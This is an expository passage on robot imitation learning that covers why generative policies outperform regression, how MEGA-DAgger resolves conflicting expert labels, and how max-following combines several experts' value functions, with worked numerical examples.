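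This headline result compares regression and flow using the best architecture for each, which favors regression. On Tool-Hang with exact positions, one architecture averaged 75 percent success with flow and 39 percent with regression, while another averaged 70 percent with flow and 64 percent with regression. Someone who used only the first architecture might well conclude that regression doesn't work.

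Pan and colleagues then looked for modes directly by sampling many actions from flow policies in states chosen for their ambiguity. One was the symmetric position in Push-T, where the robot could push a T-shaped block equally well from either side. The samples formed a single cluster, and in the Push-T example they all went to the same side.

They also changed how the trained flow policies turn noise into actions. One version always started from zero noise, one drew random noise as usual, and one averaged the actions from 64 random draws.

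| Task | Success with zero noise (%) | Success with random noise (%) | Success with mean of 64 (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 97 | 97 | 95 |
| Kitchen | 99 | 99 | 97 |
| Tool-Hang | 78 | 80 | 76 |

In the stationary car example, using zero noise would steer straight into the obstacle. Using the mean of 64 draws would do the same except about once in 10,000 times, because avoiding the obstacle would require at least 48 of the draws to fall on one side. A loss of 2 to 4 points is far smaller than the loss from hitting the obstacle almost every time.

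However, this test detects modes in the trained policy, which may differ from those in the experts' data. A flow policy that learned to go only right would pass easily even if half of the drivers went left. It would also beat a regression policy that averaged the two sides, so its advantage could still come from avoiding averaging.

Retraining on data without conflicting actions tests this possibility. On Tool-Hang, flow policies trained on the original data succeeded 78 percent of the time and regression policies 58 percent. Pan and colleagues then ran a trained flow policy with its noise fixed at zero to collect a new dataset with exactly one action for each state. Policies trained on this dataset succeeded 72 percent of the time with flow and 64 percent with regression.

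The researchers stress the 8 points that remain, which conflicting labels can't explain. The other 12 points matter too, because they disappeared along with the human variation. Some of that variation may have been real conflict, but some was probably ordinary noise, because a trained policy also moves more regularly than a person does.

A further experiment makes conflict look less important. Pan and colleagues used smaller networks on Tool-Hang and added pauses to the recorded behavior, so that similar states sometimes came with different actions. Averaged over the three architectures, flow led regression by 29 points on the human data, 15 on the zero-noise data, 8 on the data with pauses, and 11 on the data with both pauses and noise. If conflict were the main cause of flow's lead, adding it should have widened the gap.

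### Why regression rarely averages in practice

A network that minimizes squared error outputs the mean of the actions that experts take for the *same* observation. But as in driving, observations almost never repeat in these datasets, and a typical task has only a few hundred demonstrations. A flexible network can therefore pass left in one recorded situation and right in another that differs only slightly.

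Pan and colleagues found signs of such switching in the kitchen task. Its 566 demonstrations complete four subtasks in varying orders, and regression policies varied the order about as much as flow policies did. Regression policies are deterministic, so this variety must come from differences in the situations. When the researchers disturbed the robot slightly, the regression policies' actions also changed more than the flow policies' did. In Push-T with exact positions, sensitivity was 0.90 for regression and 0.45 for flow.

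Overfitting might help here. Park and Levine found that success kept rising after the loss on held-out data began to worsen. They suspect that an overfitted policy follows the nearest recorded motion more closely. It would then in effect be selecting one demonstration, though nobody designed it to.

### Other explanations for the gap

Pan and colleagues credit the advantage of generative policies to noise during training combined with repeated refinement of the action. To isolate these two factors, they built a *minimal iterative policy* (MIP) that makes only two passes through the network. The first pass predicts an action from the observation. In training, the second pass receives the expert's action, scaled to 90 percent with a little noise added, and learns to recover the original. At run time, it instead receives the first pass's prediction, scaled the same way but without noise.

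MIP matched flow on most of the benchmarks. On Tool-Hang, it succeeded 80 percent of the time. A version with one pass and training noise succeeded 54 percent of the time, as did a version with two passes and no noise. Training only the final output, without a target for the first pass, gave a 42 percent success rate.

MIP outputs one action per observation, so it can't represent two modes, but in principle it can still choose one. If 60 percent of the drivers steer right, the first pass predicts the mean, +4 degrees. With angles measured in units of 20 degrees as before, the second pass was trained on inputs clustered tightly around −18 and +18 degrees, but it now receives +3.6 degrees. An ideal second pass would treat this as a badly distorted +18 and output +20. A real network wasn't trained on inputs like that and might output anything. MIP's success therefore shows that a robot doesn't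 need the full distribution of expert actions, but it is weaker evidence that averaging was never a problem.

Pan and colleagues' explanation is that when the robot drifts off course, refinement keeps its actions close to the kinds experts took. All their methods predicted held-out expert actions about equally well, but after small disturbances, flow and MIP produced actions closer to the range that experts took in neighboring states. They don't know why this happens. Zhou and colleagues object that the measurement can't distinguish this tendency from better generalization overall.

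Zhou and colleagues propose a different cause, which is that squared error lets a few badly predicted actions dominate training. The gradient, which determines how much each example changes the network, is proportional to the prediction error, so an error of 10 degrees has ten times the effect of an error of 1 degree. This weighting would be appropriate if errors followed a normal distribution of constant width. In the robot data, however, the typical error varied between observations, and very large errors were more common than in a normal distribution. The worst-predicted tenth of observations accounted for a disproportionate share of the gradient, and on one benchmark that share grew during training.

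Flow training partly avoids this because the network receives a noisy copy of the expert's action. When the noise is low, even an unusual action is easy to recover, so it doesn't produce a very large error. Zhou and colleagues found that the gradients at low noise were spread much more evenly across the observations.

If this explanation is right, a better loss should close the gap without any sampling. Zhou and colleagues kept a regression policy but had it predict both an action and the size of its likely error. They also replaced the normal distribution with a Student-t distribution, which gives large errors a higher probability. With their preferred setting, an error e times the predicted size shifts the predicted action during training in proportion to 5e/(4 + e²). An error four times the predicted size has the same effect as one of exactly the predicted size, and an error ten times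 the predicted size has about half that effect.

| Training setup | Squared error (%) | Diffusion or flow (%) | Student-t loss (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| RoboMimic, U-Net from scratch | 72.3 | 84.7 | 85.6 |
| RoboCasa-GR1, pretrained GR00T | 35.6 | 42.3 | 50.0 |
| Bridge, pretrained GR00T | 58.5 | 62.1 | 62.3 |
| Fractal, pretrained GR00T | 60.6 | 67.8 | 65.3 |
| LIBERO, pretrained π0.5 | 96.7 | 97.1 | 97.0 |

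The new policy still outputs a single action, yet it roughly matched or beat the generative policies in most of these settings. This is good evidence that much of the gap comes from how squared error treats large errors. It doesn't completely rule out conflict as a cause, because a loss that discounts large errors also discounts a small minority of experts who took another route. If the experts split evenly between left and right, the policy would still steer down the middle. Zhou and colleagues recommend their method for tasks with few competing modes.

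### Tasks where the modes are real

Jia and colleagues built tasks in which experts take different routes from the same starting point. In one, a point moves across a plane to a target through any of four passages. In another, a vehicle can cross an intersection safely by slowing down or speeding up, but an intermediate speed would presumably cause a collision.

The deterministic policy in these tests starts from the robot's recent actions instead of random noise. It sometimes learned faster than any other policy, but often failed entirely on the same task in another run. In the navigation task, it frequently got stuck near an obstacle. As supporters of random sampling would predict, an ordinary flow policy divided 100 attempts almost evenly among the four passages, with 20, 24, 29 and 24 successes.

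Jia and colleagues argue that a robot needs this randomness only at decision points. Their MARS policy starts from a blend of recent actions and noise, and a small network sets the proportions. During training, the policy looks up the 20 recorded moments with the most similar recent actions. If the experts' next actions vary widely among those moments, the policy learns to use more noise there. On four real-robot tasks, success was 16.67 percent better than with ordinary flow, and the time to compute an action fell from about 28 milliseconds to 5. Both policies sample, so this comparison doesn't measure how much regression loses by averaging. Each task also had only 10 or 20 attempts.

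Sampling doesn't guarantee variety either. In *Immiscible Diffusion Policy*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) trained diffusion policies on Push-T from a position where pushing clockwise and counterclockwise work equally well, with the two directions exactly balanced in every training batch. The policies still pushed in their more common direction in 97.6 percent of attempts on average, and eight of the ten never pushed in the other. The more common direction varied between training runs, so the task itself didn't favor one.

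The data contained both options, since a denoiser that Zhang and colleagues computed directly from the demonstrations, without training a network, produced both directions about equally often. They trace the collapse to the random pairing of actions with noise. Two nearly identical noisy inputs can come from opposite actions, so the network learns something close to the average response and has trouble separating the two directions later. Small chance differences in training then push it toward one direction.

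To fix this, they pair the actions and noise samples within each batch so that the total distance between each action and its paired noise sample is as small as possible. Clockwise and counterclockwise pushes then tend to start from different regions of the noise. The pairing happens only during training and needs no mode labels.

| Task | Share of the least-used mode, standard → matched (%) | Success, standard → matched (%) |
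|---|---|---|
| Push-T | 2.4 → 35.0 | 95.2 → 95.4 (target coverage) |
| Stack Blocks | 3.3 → 20.0 | 96.7 → 96.7 |
| Place Bread | 4.4 → 33.3 | 100 → 97.8 |
| Place Shoe | 0 → 16.0 | 100 → 93.3 |
| Rotate QR Code | 0 → 11.1 | 86.7 → 73.3 |
| Fruit-to-Plate, real humanoid | 0 → 50 | 75 → 60 |
| Can-to-Bin, real humanoid | 0 → 50 | 100 → 90 |

Restoring the rarer mode didn't make the robots more successful. Performance was practically unchanged on two tasks and lower on the other five, though several of these differences amount to only a few attempts. Part of the loss came from the restored mode itself, which succeeded in only 40 percent of the attempts that used it in Rotate QR Code.

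Collapsing onto one good route seems fine if only task success matters. A second route should become valuable when something blocks the first, as Zhang and colleagues argue, but they kept every route open in their tests.

The collapse could also explain the single clusters that Pan and colleagues found in Push-T. Experts may well have gone both ways while the flow policy learned only one. Averaging still can't have hurt much on that task, since regression did nearly as well.

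### Data from several human operators

Different people are an obvious source of conflicting actions, so mixing their demonstrations should hurt regression most. RoboMimic, one of the benchmark suites Pan and colleagues used, has demonstrations from proficient operators and separate sets from operators of mixed skill. The figures below are success rates, averaged over the three architectures, for policies that receive exact positions.

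| Task and operators | Regression (%) | Flow (%) | MIP (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Square, proficient | 87 | 92 | 92 |
| Square, mixed | 65 | 76 | 78 |
| Transport, proficient | 50 | 69 | 68 |
| Transport, mixed | 14 | 34 | 40 |

Mixed data hurt every method. On Square, it widened flow's lead over regression from 5 points to 10. On Transport, the lead stayed at about 20 points, but flow succeeded only a third of the time with mixed data, so regression's shortfall was much larger in proportion. With camera images, flow led by about 6 points on Square and 4 or 5 on Transport, regardless of which operators supplied the data.

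MIP did slightly better than flow on both mixed datasets, even though it always gives the same action for the same observation. The operators also differed in skill, so much of the loss in performance may come from clumsy demonstrations rather than from conflicts between equally good routes. A cleaner test would use several equally skilled operators with different habits.

### How often is averaging the real culprit?

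On most of the standard benchmarks, regression does about as well as flow, leaving only a small gap that averaging could explain. On Tool-Hang, the gap is a much larger 20 points, but conflicting human actions account for at most about 12 of them, and probably fewer. Averaging is much more likely to be the cause of poor performance when a task offers a symmetric choice from a fixed starting point, as in the navigation task or at the stationary car.

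These conclusions may not carry over to much larger datasets. Park and Levine note that many studies of behavior cloning use only 50 to 300 demonstrations per task, while recent large robot systems train on orders of magnitude more data. Most of the tests here used small datasets. Zhang and colleagues used 206 demonstrations for each simulated task, and Jia and colleagues used 50 to 200 per task. With so few, a regression policy can usually find a small difference between situations where the expert went left and those where it went right. As demonstrations fill in the space between those situations, that difference becomes less informative, and training on squared error moves the policy back toward the mean. Park and Levine can generate unlimited simulated data, which would make it possible to measure when that starts to happen.

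## How can a learner find contradictory labels and keep only the best action?

A designer can remove conflicts from the data before training. *MEGA-DAgger* (Sun, Yang and colleagues, 2023) does this for autonomous racing, where a car has to overtake an opponent without crashing. It looks for similar situations with different labels, scores each label, and replaces the lower-scoring labels with the best one.

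MEGA-DAgger extends HG-DAgger to several experts who all make mistakes. Each round of training has four steps:

1. The experts take turns supervising. The learner drives one rollout per expert, meaning one attempt that ends in an overtake or a crash. As in HG-DAgger, the expert steps in when needed, and only those interventions become labels.
2. A safety filter checks the expert's driving. If it becomes dangerous, the filter ends the rollout and deletes the 70 steps that led up to the danger.
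3. After each rollout, the method compares the new observations with everything stored so far. Within each group of similar observations, the action with the highest score replaces all the other actions.
4. Once every expert has had a turn, the learner retrains on the whole dataset.

### Filtering out unsafe driving

The filter uses a *control barrier function*, a quantity that stays positive as long as the car is safe. If d is the distance to the nearest obstacle, which can be the opponent or the edge of the track, and α is the smallest safe distance, the function is

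h = d² − α².

Sun and colleagues set α to 0.42. (Their formula has a minus sign between the squared x and y distances where a squared distance needs a plus, which is probably a misprint.) The safety score at step t is

σₜ = hₜ₊₁ − (1 − γ)hₜ, with 0 < γ ≤ 1.

A negative score ends the rollout. The score can turn negative while the car is still outside the minimum distance, because it also depends on how fast the gap is closing. With γ = 0.5, a car at distance 1.0 has h = 0.82, so h must be at least 0.41 at the next step. If the car closes to 0.8, h is 0.46 and the score is +0.05, so the rollout continues. If it closes to 0.7, h is 0.31 and the score is −0.10, so the rollout ends.

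The mistake usually happens some time before that point, so the filter also deletes earlier steps. Sun and colleagues trained ten preliminary policies with cutoffs from 0 to 100 steps, and the policy with a 70-step cutoff had the most overtakes and the fewest collisions.

They also tested the filter separately, with a single expert that made deliberate errors at rates from 10 to 100 percent. The policy trained on filtered data did much better than one trained on the same amount of data after random deletion. The filter removed 22 percent of the data when the expert was most reliable and 82 percent when it was least reliable. Even with the least reliable expert, the learner overtook about 30 percent of the time, because some of the expert's wrong turns happened to lead past the opponent on the other side.

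### Grouping similar scans and scoring their labels

The learner sees the track through a laser scanner. Each observation is a list of 108 distances, one for each direction. To compare two scans, MEGA-DAgger calculates their *cosine similarity*,

cos(O₁, O₂) = (O₁ · O₂) / (‖O₁‖ ‖O₂‖),

which is the cosine of the angle between the two lists when each is treated as a vector. Scans with a similarity above 0.95 count as the same situation.

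Each label in a group then gets a score that adds normalized safety and normalized speed:

ω = (σ − σ_min)/(σ_max − σ_min) + (v − v_min)/(v_max − v_min).

Suppose a group contains three demonstrations:

| Demonstration | Safety | Speed | Normalized safety | Normalized speed | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 6 | 0 | 0.67 | 0.67 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 4 | 1 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 3 | 0.4 | 7 | 0.67 | 1 | 1.67 |

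The learner selects the third demonstration, although it isn't the safest. It keeps all three observations and labels each with the third action. This is the main difference from the filter, which discards the observation along with the action.

The paper's notation doesn't specify whether the minimum and maximum used for normalization come from the group itself. If they do, as assumed here, then in a group of two where one expert is safer and the other faster, both always score exactly 1, whether the faster expert gives up a little safety or nearly all of it.

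The first two demonstrations above tie when they are the only ones, but adding a third breaks the tie, even if it is a poor one. Adding one with safety 0.2 and speed 1 makes the second demonstration win by 1.6 to 1. Adding one with safety 0 and speed 4 instead makes the first win by 1.4 to 1. The added demonstration scores 0 both times, yet it determines which action the learner copies. Fixed scales for safety and speed would avoid this.

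### The overtaking experiment

Sun and colleagues tested the full method in a simulator for small race cars. The opponent was a program that had won a 2022 racing competition by switching to whichever lane was free. The five experts were copies of the same program, each with a different random seed and altered to reverse its steering with probability 0.5. The learner trained for 1,000 rollouts, and the researchers repeated the evaluation in five trials.

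| Driver | Collisions (%) | Overtakes (%) |
|---|---|---|
| MEGA-DAgger | 21.2 | 78.1 |
| Expert 1 | 34.0 | 65.7 |
| Expert 2 | 40.1 | 59.4 |
| Expert 3 | 29.1 | 70.6 |
| Expert 4 | 39.2 | 60.5 |
| Expert 5 | 31.7 | 68.1 |

The learner's collision rate was 7.9 points lower than the best expert's, and its overtaking rate was 7.5 points higher. Standard deviations across trials were 2 to 3 points, so gaps this large are unlikely to be due to chance.

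On two maps, MEGA-DAgger was about 45 percent better on both measures than plain HG-DAgger, and about 15 percent better than HG-DAgger with the safety filter. Most of the improvement over plain HG-DAgger therefore came with the filter. DAgger and behavior cloning did worst.

Performance peaked at around 300 rollouts and then slowly declined. Sun and colleagues suspect that bad demonstrations slip past the filter and build up in the dataset. Another possible cause is that top scores tend to be too high, increasingly so as the dataset and its groups grow. Anyone using the method has to know when to stop, which requires test drives and a way to count successes.

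The researchers also ran the policy on a physical car, which safely overtook a slower opponent on a straight. They show the recorded paths but give no success rate, so the test shows that the policy can work outside the simulator but gives little evidence of how reliably it does.

### Did picking the best action cause the improvement?

Sun and colleagues attribute the result to the experts' complementary strengths. They plotted where each driver crashed over 200 rollouts and found that the experts tended to crash in different parts of the track. The learner crashed 40 times, compared with 51 to 79 for the experts. If this explanation is right, the method learns each stretch of track from an expert who handles it well.

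But the five experts are one controller with five random seeds, so none has a skill the others lack. The differences between their collision rates may also come from the seeds. If all five had the same true rate of about 35 percent, single runs of 100 rollouts would scatter by nearly 5 points, which is roughly how much the experts' averages scatter. Averages over five independent trials should scatter by only about 2 points. Each seed may therefore have produced much of the same pattern of errors in every trial, which could look like a specialty on a crash map.

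The learner may therefore have beaten its experts by recovering the original program from five corrupted copies. Canceling out errors is useful, but it doesn't show that the method can combine the skills of a driver who is good on bends with those of one who is good in traffic. The paper doesn't give the original program's collision rate without the reversals, which would show how much of its skill the learner recovered.

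The baselines also don't isolate the effect of conflict resolution. Both HG-DAgger versions learned from one expert, while MEGA-DAgger learned from five, so the 15 percent gain could come from more varied data, conflict resolution, or both. The threshold study comes closest to separating these effects. A threshold of 1 turns conflict resolution off but keeps the filter and all five experts, and a threshold of 0.95 gave the best results of those tried. This is some evidence that overwriting labels helps, though the paper reports these results only as surface plots.

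Even so, overwriting both makes the labels within a group agree and chooses which label they agree on. A useful control would overwrite every label in a group with one of that group's actions, chosen at random. If that worked nearly as well, the safety and speed score would matter little.

No baseline averaged the labels either, so the experiment doesn't show that selecting beats averaging. Averaging would probably have done badly here because of how the researchers built the experts. If an expert reverses its steering half the time, a correct angle a appears as often as −a, and the mean is 0 regardless of a. At this error rate, the filter removed 34 percent of the data. Even if everything it removed was reversed steering, the mean of the remaining labels would be only about half the correct angle. A majority vote of those labels would often recover the correct angle without any score. Averaging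 would be much more likely to work with human drivers who oversteer a little one time and understeer the next.

In a constructed example from *Accuracy Is Not Value* (2026), an averaging baseline beats copying either of two supervisors. The supervisors err in opposite directions on the same quantity, by +1.5 and −2.5, and the learner is too simple to represent everything they teach. Copying the better supervisor gives the learner a squared error of 4.25, and copying the worse one gives 8.25. Training on an equal blend gives 2.25, which is lower even than the better supervisor's own error of 3.25. The blend does equally well in the mirror-image problem, where the other supervisor is better, so the learner doesn't need to know which supervisor is better.

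Gawas and colleagues, who cite MEGA-DAgger, have since described a general version of DAgger that would suit this comparison. In each state, it can query several experts and combine their answers using an interchangeable rule, such as a majority vote or an average. However, Gawas and colleagues did not test it with several experts.

### What cosine similarity misses

Grouping errors limit how well a method can resolve conflicting labels. If the method puts two different situations in one group, it replaces a correct label with an action meant for the other situation.

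Cosine similarity compares the shape of two scans and ignores their scale. The scans (1, 2, 3) and (2, 4, 6) have a similarity of exactly 1, although every obstacle in the second is twice as far away. A car may need to swerve immediately in the first situation but has time to wait in the second. This exact case is rare on a real track because its width stays about the same. It would matter more for a learner that trains on both narrow and wide tracks.

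Nearby obstacles also have little influence on the result. Suppose the walls are 5 meters away in all 108 directions, except that the opponent covers seven directions at a distance of 1 meter. Take one scan with the opponent on the left and another with the opponent on the right. In 94 directions both scans read 5, and in 14 directions one reads 5 and the other 1, so

cos = (94 × 25 + 14 × 5) / (101 × 25 + 7 × 1) = 2,420 / 2,532 ≈ 0.956.

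The left and right scans have a similarity of 0.956, so they count as the same situation at a threshold of 0.95, and the label for steering away from one opponent could overwrite the label for steering away from the other. A scan with no opponent has a similarity of 0.979 with either of them. The long distances to the walls dominate the sum, although they matter least for avoiding a crash. Using the reciprocal of each distance would give close obstacles more weight and cut the similarity between the left and right scans to 0.59.

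Real scans vary more than this example, and the dataset contains only moments when an expert had taken over, so such mix-ups may be less common in practice. But Sun and colleagues found that the threshold matters a great deal. When they set it too low, the method treated dissimilar states as similar, and the policy failed to learn to overtake. A threshold that is too high leaves conflicts in place.

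It isn't clear which similarity threshold produced the main results. Sun and colleagues listed 0.99 in the first version of the paper and 0.95 in the 2024 revision, but the comparison with the five experts is identical in both. Lowering the threshold from 0.99 to 0.95 more than doubles the angle allowed between two scans, from about 8 degrees to about 18.

Groups can also overlap. If scan A has a similarity of 0.95 with scan B, and B has 0.95 with C, the similarity between A and C can be as low as 0.805. Whether C is assigned A's action then depends on the order in which the method processes the scans. Over many rollouts, a high-scoring action could spread step by step to situations very different from the original one.

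A designer can check a similarity measure before relying on it. *How Much of Your VLA Is kNN* (2026), a study of robot policies that predict actions by looking up similar recorded moments, proposes a test called Local Action Consistency. For each held-out observation, the test finds the most similar recorded observations, measures the distance between the actions that followed them, and compares it with the typical distance between actions in the same task. If the neighbors' actions are hardly more alike than random pairs of actions, the measure is probably grouping the wrong situations together.

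With several experts, a poor result could also mean that the experts conflict. Running the test on each expert's data separately would help tell these causes apart, since a consistent expert should act similarly in similar situations.

The training loss can't show whether the learner kept the best action. *Learning from the Best* (2026) filters out jerky demonstrations so that actions vary less among nearby observations, which lowers the minimum loss a policy can reach. Overwriting every label in a group with the winning action removes the variation within that group, so the loss falls whether or not that action is right.

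### A score that looks one step ahead

MEGA-DAgger's score measures the car's speed now and its clearance one step later. An expert who enters a bend too fast is moving quickly and still has plenty of clearance, so that expert's action can score highest in its group. The filter catches this if the danger appears within the next 70 steps and while the expert is still in control. It doesn't help if the learner has regained control by then, or if the action only leads to a slow line through the bend.

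*Safeguarding Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning for Connected and Automated Vehicles* (2026) added filters to ten unsafe driving policies to correct dangerous actions while the vehicles were moving. The filters that imposed a one-step barrier condition still allowed collisions, mostly at the edges of the lane. Each of these collisions followed a moment when no available action satisfied the condition, so the check had reacted too late. Among the filters that ran separately on each vehicle, only those with a backup maneuver in reserve prevented all collisions, on both familiar and unfamiliar maps. MEGA-DAgger uses its barrier to sort data, not to correct a moving car, so the failures aren't directly comparable, but its score is also based on only one step.

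Other methods score actions by later results. *PGDG* (2026), which generates training data for two-armed robots, relabels only the riskiest states in its dataset, favoring replacement actions that still lead to completing the task. Changing only a few states limits the damage from bad replacements. *SARM* (2025) keeps every label but changes how much each one counts in training. A model trained to recognize progress from camera images estimates how much progress the robot makes over the next several steps, and labels followed by more progress get more weight. An error in that estimate gives a label the wrong weight, whereas an error in MEGA-DAgger's score can erase a correct label. The value function would be the most complete score, if the learner can estimate it.

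Hand-made scores are risky for another reason. *Deployment-Time Reliability of Learned Robot Policies* (2026) found that intuitive measures of data quality sometimes produced worse policies than choosing demonstrations at random. Safety plus speed is a sensible measure for racing, but Sun and colleagues expect other tasks to need their own measures. To use the method for pouring coffee, someone would have to invent a score and test whether it beats random selection.

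*Curating Demonstrations using Online Experience* (2025) learns the score instead. It trains a first policy on all the demonstrations and has it attempt the task many times. It then trains a classifier to predict from a state whether the attempt will succeed, and keeps a demonstration only if its average predicted success is high enough. No one has to design a score by hand, but the method keeps or drops whole demonstrations, so it can't take the first half of a maneuver from one expert and the second half from another.

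### Overwriting, deleting or loosening a label

Deleting a suspect label is safer than overwriting it, because a deletion can't add a wrong action to the data. *Good in Bad (GiB)* (Sojib, Ghattas and colleagues, 2026) deletes only the faulty parts of a demonstration. For example, it can remove a clumsy attempt to pick up a mug and keep the good placement that follows. The method first gives low weight to demonstrations whose actions, path or final state differ from the majority's. It then models the typical features of each subtask and removes the segments that lie furthest from them. Policies trained on the remaining data did better than policies trained on the full dataset.

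This approach needs no safety or speed score, but it assumes that good demonstrations outnumber bad ones, and it can penalize a rare but valid route. Sojib and colleagues describe each subtask with a single bell curve, which fits poorly when experts take two separate routes. In the stationary car example, driving straight into the car would look like the most typical behavior. The effect may be weaker in their method because it uses learned features instead of raw steering angles.

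Overwriting keeps more data, and Li, Della Santina and Kober (2026) tested it on robot arms in *Old Experience, New Lessons*. A single expert occasionally corrected the robot, which also collected many observations while nobody intervened. Li and colleagues used later versions of the learner to relabel those older observations, because the later versions had been trained on more corrections.

The SeRA method adds two safeguards. It accepts a new label only if at least ten later versions of the learner give similar actions. It also treats the label as the center of a range of acceptable actions, with a radius equal to the distance between the new action and the old one. If the robot originally turned 4 degrees and the new label is 10, any turn from 4 to 16 degrees is acceptable. Training makes actions in that range more likely without requiring a turn of exactly 10 degrees.

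The table shows success rates when all methods trained on the same recorded data:

| Training labels | PushT (%) | PickCan (%) | Square (%) | TwoArmLift (%) | ThreePiece (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complete expert corrections only | 86.5 | 99.8 | 90.8 | 87.6 | 93.3 |
| Exact new labels, with agreement check | 66.4 | 11.9 | 65.0 | 92.9 | 37.6 |
| Ranges, no agreement check | 84.5 | not tested | 31.4 | 26.7 | 9.5 |
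| Ranges, with agreement check (SeRA) | 92.0 | 99.8 | 96.3 | 98.0 | 98.9 |

Exact relabeling made the policy worse on four of the five tasks, and on PickCan it ruined a policy that had been nearly perfect. Results varied widely between training runs, but the drops in performance are too large to dismiss. Li and colleagues suspect that the learner's errors enter the labels and that the next policy learns them as correct.

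With both safeguards, relabeling helped, though part of SeRA's lead comes from its use of incomplete expert corrections. Relabeling added between 0 and 4.5 points over a version that used those corrections but no new labels. On a real tomato-picking robot, SeRA succeeded in 16 of 20 attempts, compared with 12 for the version without relabeling.

MEGA-DAgger avoids the worst of this feedback because its replacement labels are always actions that an expert took, though in a slightly different situation. If the opponent is 1.2 meters ahead in one scan and 1.4 meters ahead in another, the best steering angles differ a little, but overwriting one label with the other makes them equal. Treating the winning action as the center of a range would allow for that difference while still counting actions far outside the range as wrong.

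## Why can following the best expert in each state beat every expert?

MEGA-DAgger's score covers only one step ahead, while a value function counts all the reward that follows. If the learner knows every expert's value function, two simple rules guarantee that it does at least as well as every expert from every state, and they can make it do much better.

### Two rules for choosing an action

Write Vᵏ(s) for the value of expert k in state s. The highest of these values is

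M(s) = maxₖ Vᵏ(s).

*Max-following* does whatever the expert with the highest value would do:

a = πᵏ(s), where k is the expert with Vᵏ(s) = M(s).

The learner repeats this comparison at every step, so it can follow one driver around a bend and another through the traffic after the bend.

*Max-aggregation* looks one step ahead. It considers every possible action a, including actions that no expert would take, and picks the one with the highest

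r(s, a) + E[M(s′)],

where r is the immediate reward and s′ is the next state. The second term assumes that the best single expert for s′ takes over there and finishes the drive. The learner doesn't really hand over, though. When it reaches s′, it chooses again.

### A bend followed by traffic

Suppose every drive has a bend followed by a stretch of traffic, and nothing the driver does on the bend changes the traffic. Driver A is good on bends and driver B is good in traffic.

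| Who drives | Reward on the bend | Reward in traffic | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A throughout | 1.0 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| B throughout | 0.3 | 0.8 | 1.1 |
| Even mixture of A and B | 0.65 | 0.5 | 1.15 |
| Max-following | 1.0 | 0.8 | 1.8 |

At the bend, A's value is 1.2 and B's is 1.1, so max-following copies A. In traffic, A's value is 0.2 and B's is 0.8, so max-following copies B. It earns 1.8 in total, 50 percent more than the better driver, while the mixture earns only the average of the two drivers. Max-aggregation also earns 1.8, because on the bend it compares 1.0 + 0.8 for A's action with 0.3 + 0.8 for B's and chooses A's.

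If A earns only 0.6 on the bend, its total drops to 0.8, while B's is still 1.1. Max-following then picks B in both stages and earns 1.1, no more than B alone, although A is still twice as good on the bend. A's value at the bend is lower because it includes A's bad driving in traffic, even though B could take over there. Max-aggregation instead adds the 0.8 that B can earn in traffic to the reward for each expert's action on the bend. It compares 0.6 + 0.8 with 0.3 + 0.8, copies A on the bend and B in traffic, and earns 1.4.

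With these numbers, B has the higher value in both stages. Whenever one expert has the highest value everywhere, max-following copies that expert. Max-aggregation can still do better if changing a single action would improve on that expert. If A earned only 0.2 on the bend and the two drivers' actions were the only ones possible, no such change would exist, and both rules would copy B all the way. By a standard result in dynamic programming, an expert that no single change can improve is optimal.

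### Why neither rule can do worse than an expert

The guarantee comes from the *performance difference lemma*. Take any function f that gives each state a number and is zero once the drive is over. The advantage of an action relative to f is

adv(s, a) = r(s, a) + E[f(s′)] − f(s).

For any policy π that starts in s₀ and drives for T steps,

V^π(s₀) − f(s₀) = E[adv(s₀, a₀) + adv(s₁, a₁) + … + adv(s_T₋₁, a_T₋₁)].

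This follows from adding up the advantages along a drive. The rewards total V^π(s₀) on average. The terms f(s₁), f(s₂) and so on each appear once with a plus sign and once with a minus sign, so they cancel. The final f is zero, so the only f term left is −f(s₀).

So if a policy's expected advantage is never negative, its value is at least f(s₀). Any state can be the starting state, so this bound holds in every state. Cheng and colleagues apply the lemma with f = M.

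Suppose max-following copies expert k in state s. Then M(s) = Vᵏ(s), and M(s′) is at least Vᵏ(s′) because M is the highest value. The expected advantage is therefore

r + E[M(s′)] − M(s) ≥ r + E[Vᵏ(s′)] − Vᵏ(s) = 0.

The last step holds because an expert's value is its immediate reward plus its value in the next state. Max-following therefore earns at least M(s), which is at least as high as any expert's value. Max-aggregation picks the action with the largest advantage, so its advantage can't be negative either, and the same conclusion follows.

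The lemma also shows where the gain arises. When A earns 1.0 on the bend, M is 1.2 there and 0.8 in traffic. Copying A on the bend has an advantage of 1.0 + 0.8 − 1.2 = 0.6, and copying B in traffic has an advantage of zero, so the learner earns exactly 0.6 more than the better driver. For max-following, a positive advantage always means that a different expert may be the best one in the next state.

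Max-following also solves the problem of dithering at the stationary car, where a learner that tossed a coin at each of its 16 steps rarely moved the necessary 2 meters to one side. Suppose passing safely earns a reward of 1 and the learner tosses a coin only when the two drivers' values are equal. If the vehicle is back in the middle after eight steps, either driver can still just get past the car. If the next move goes left, only the left-hand driver can, so that driver's value is 1 and the other's is 0. The learner then stays with the left-hand driver and never crashes.

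### Neither rule always beats the other

Max-aggregation did better when A earned 0.6 on the bend, but max-following can also do better. Cheng and colleagues give an example with a series of left-or-right choices, where one expert always goes left and the other always goes right. Max-following starts with the left-hand expert, switches twice and reaches the best outcome. Max-aggregation first compares the two possible next states. The best single expert would earn 0.7 from the left one and 0.75 from the right one, so max-aggregation goes right and ends up with 0.75. It underrates the left state because the best outcome there requires switching experts again later, and M only measures what a single expert would earn from that state onward.

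*Generalized policy improvement* is closely related to max-aggregation. Barreto, Dabney and colleagues (2016) developed it in *Successor Features for Transfer in Reinforcement Learning* to reuse old policies on new tasks. It picks the action with the highest maxₖ Qᵏ(s, a), where Qᵏ(s, a) is the expected reward from taking action a in state s and following expert k afterwards. The resulting policy is also at least as good as every expert.

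The two rules are identical if the learner knows which state comes next. Otherwise, generalized policy improvement rates each action using a single expert, chosen before the next state is known. Suppose a side road is equally likely to lead to bends or to traffic. Driver A earns 10 on the bends and nothing in the traffic, and driver B earns nothing on the bends and 10 in the traffic. Generalized policy improvement rates the side road at 5, because either driver would earn 5 on average. Max-aggregation rates it at 10, because A can drive the bends and B can drive the traffic. If the main road is certain to earn 7, generalized policy improvement takes the main road and max-aggregation takes the side road.

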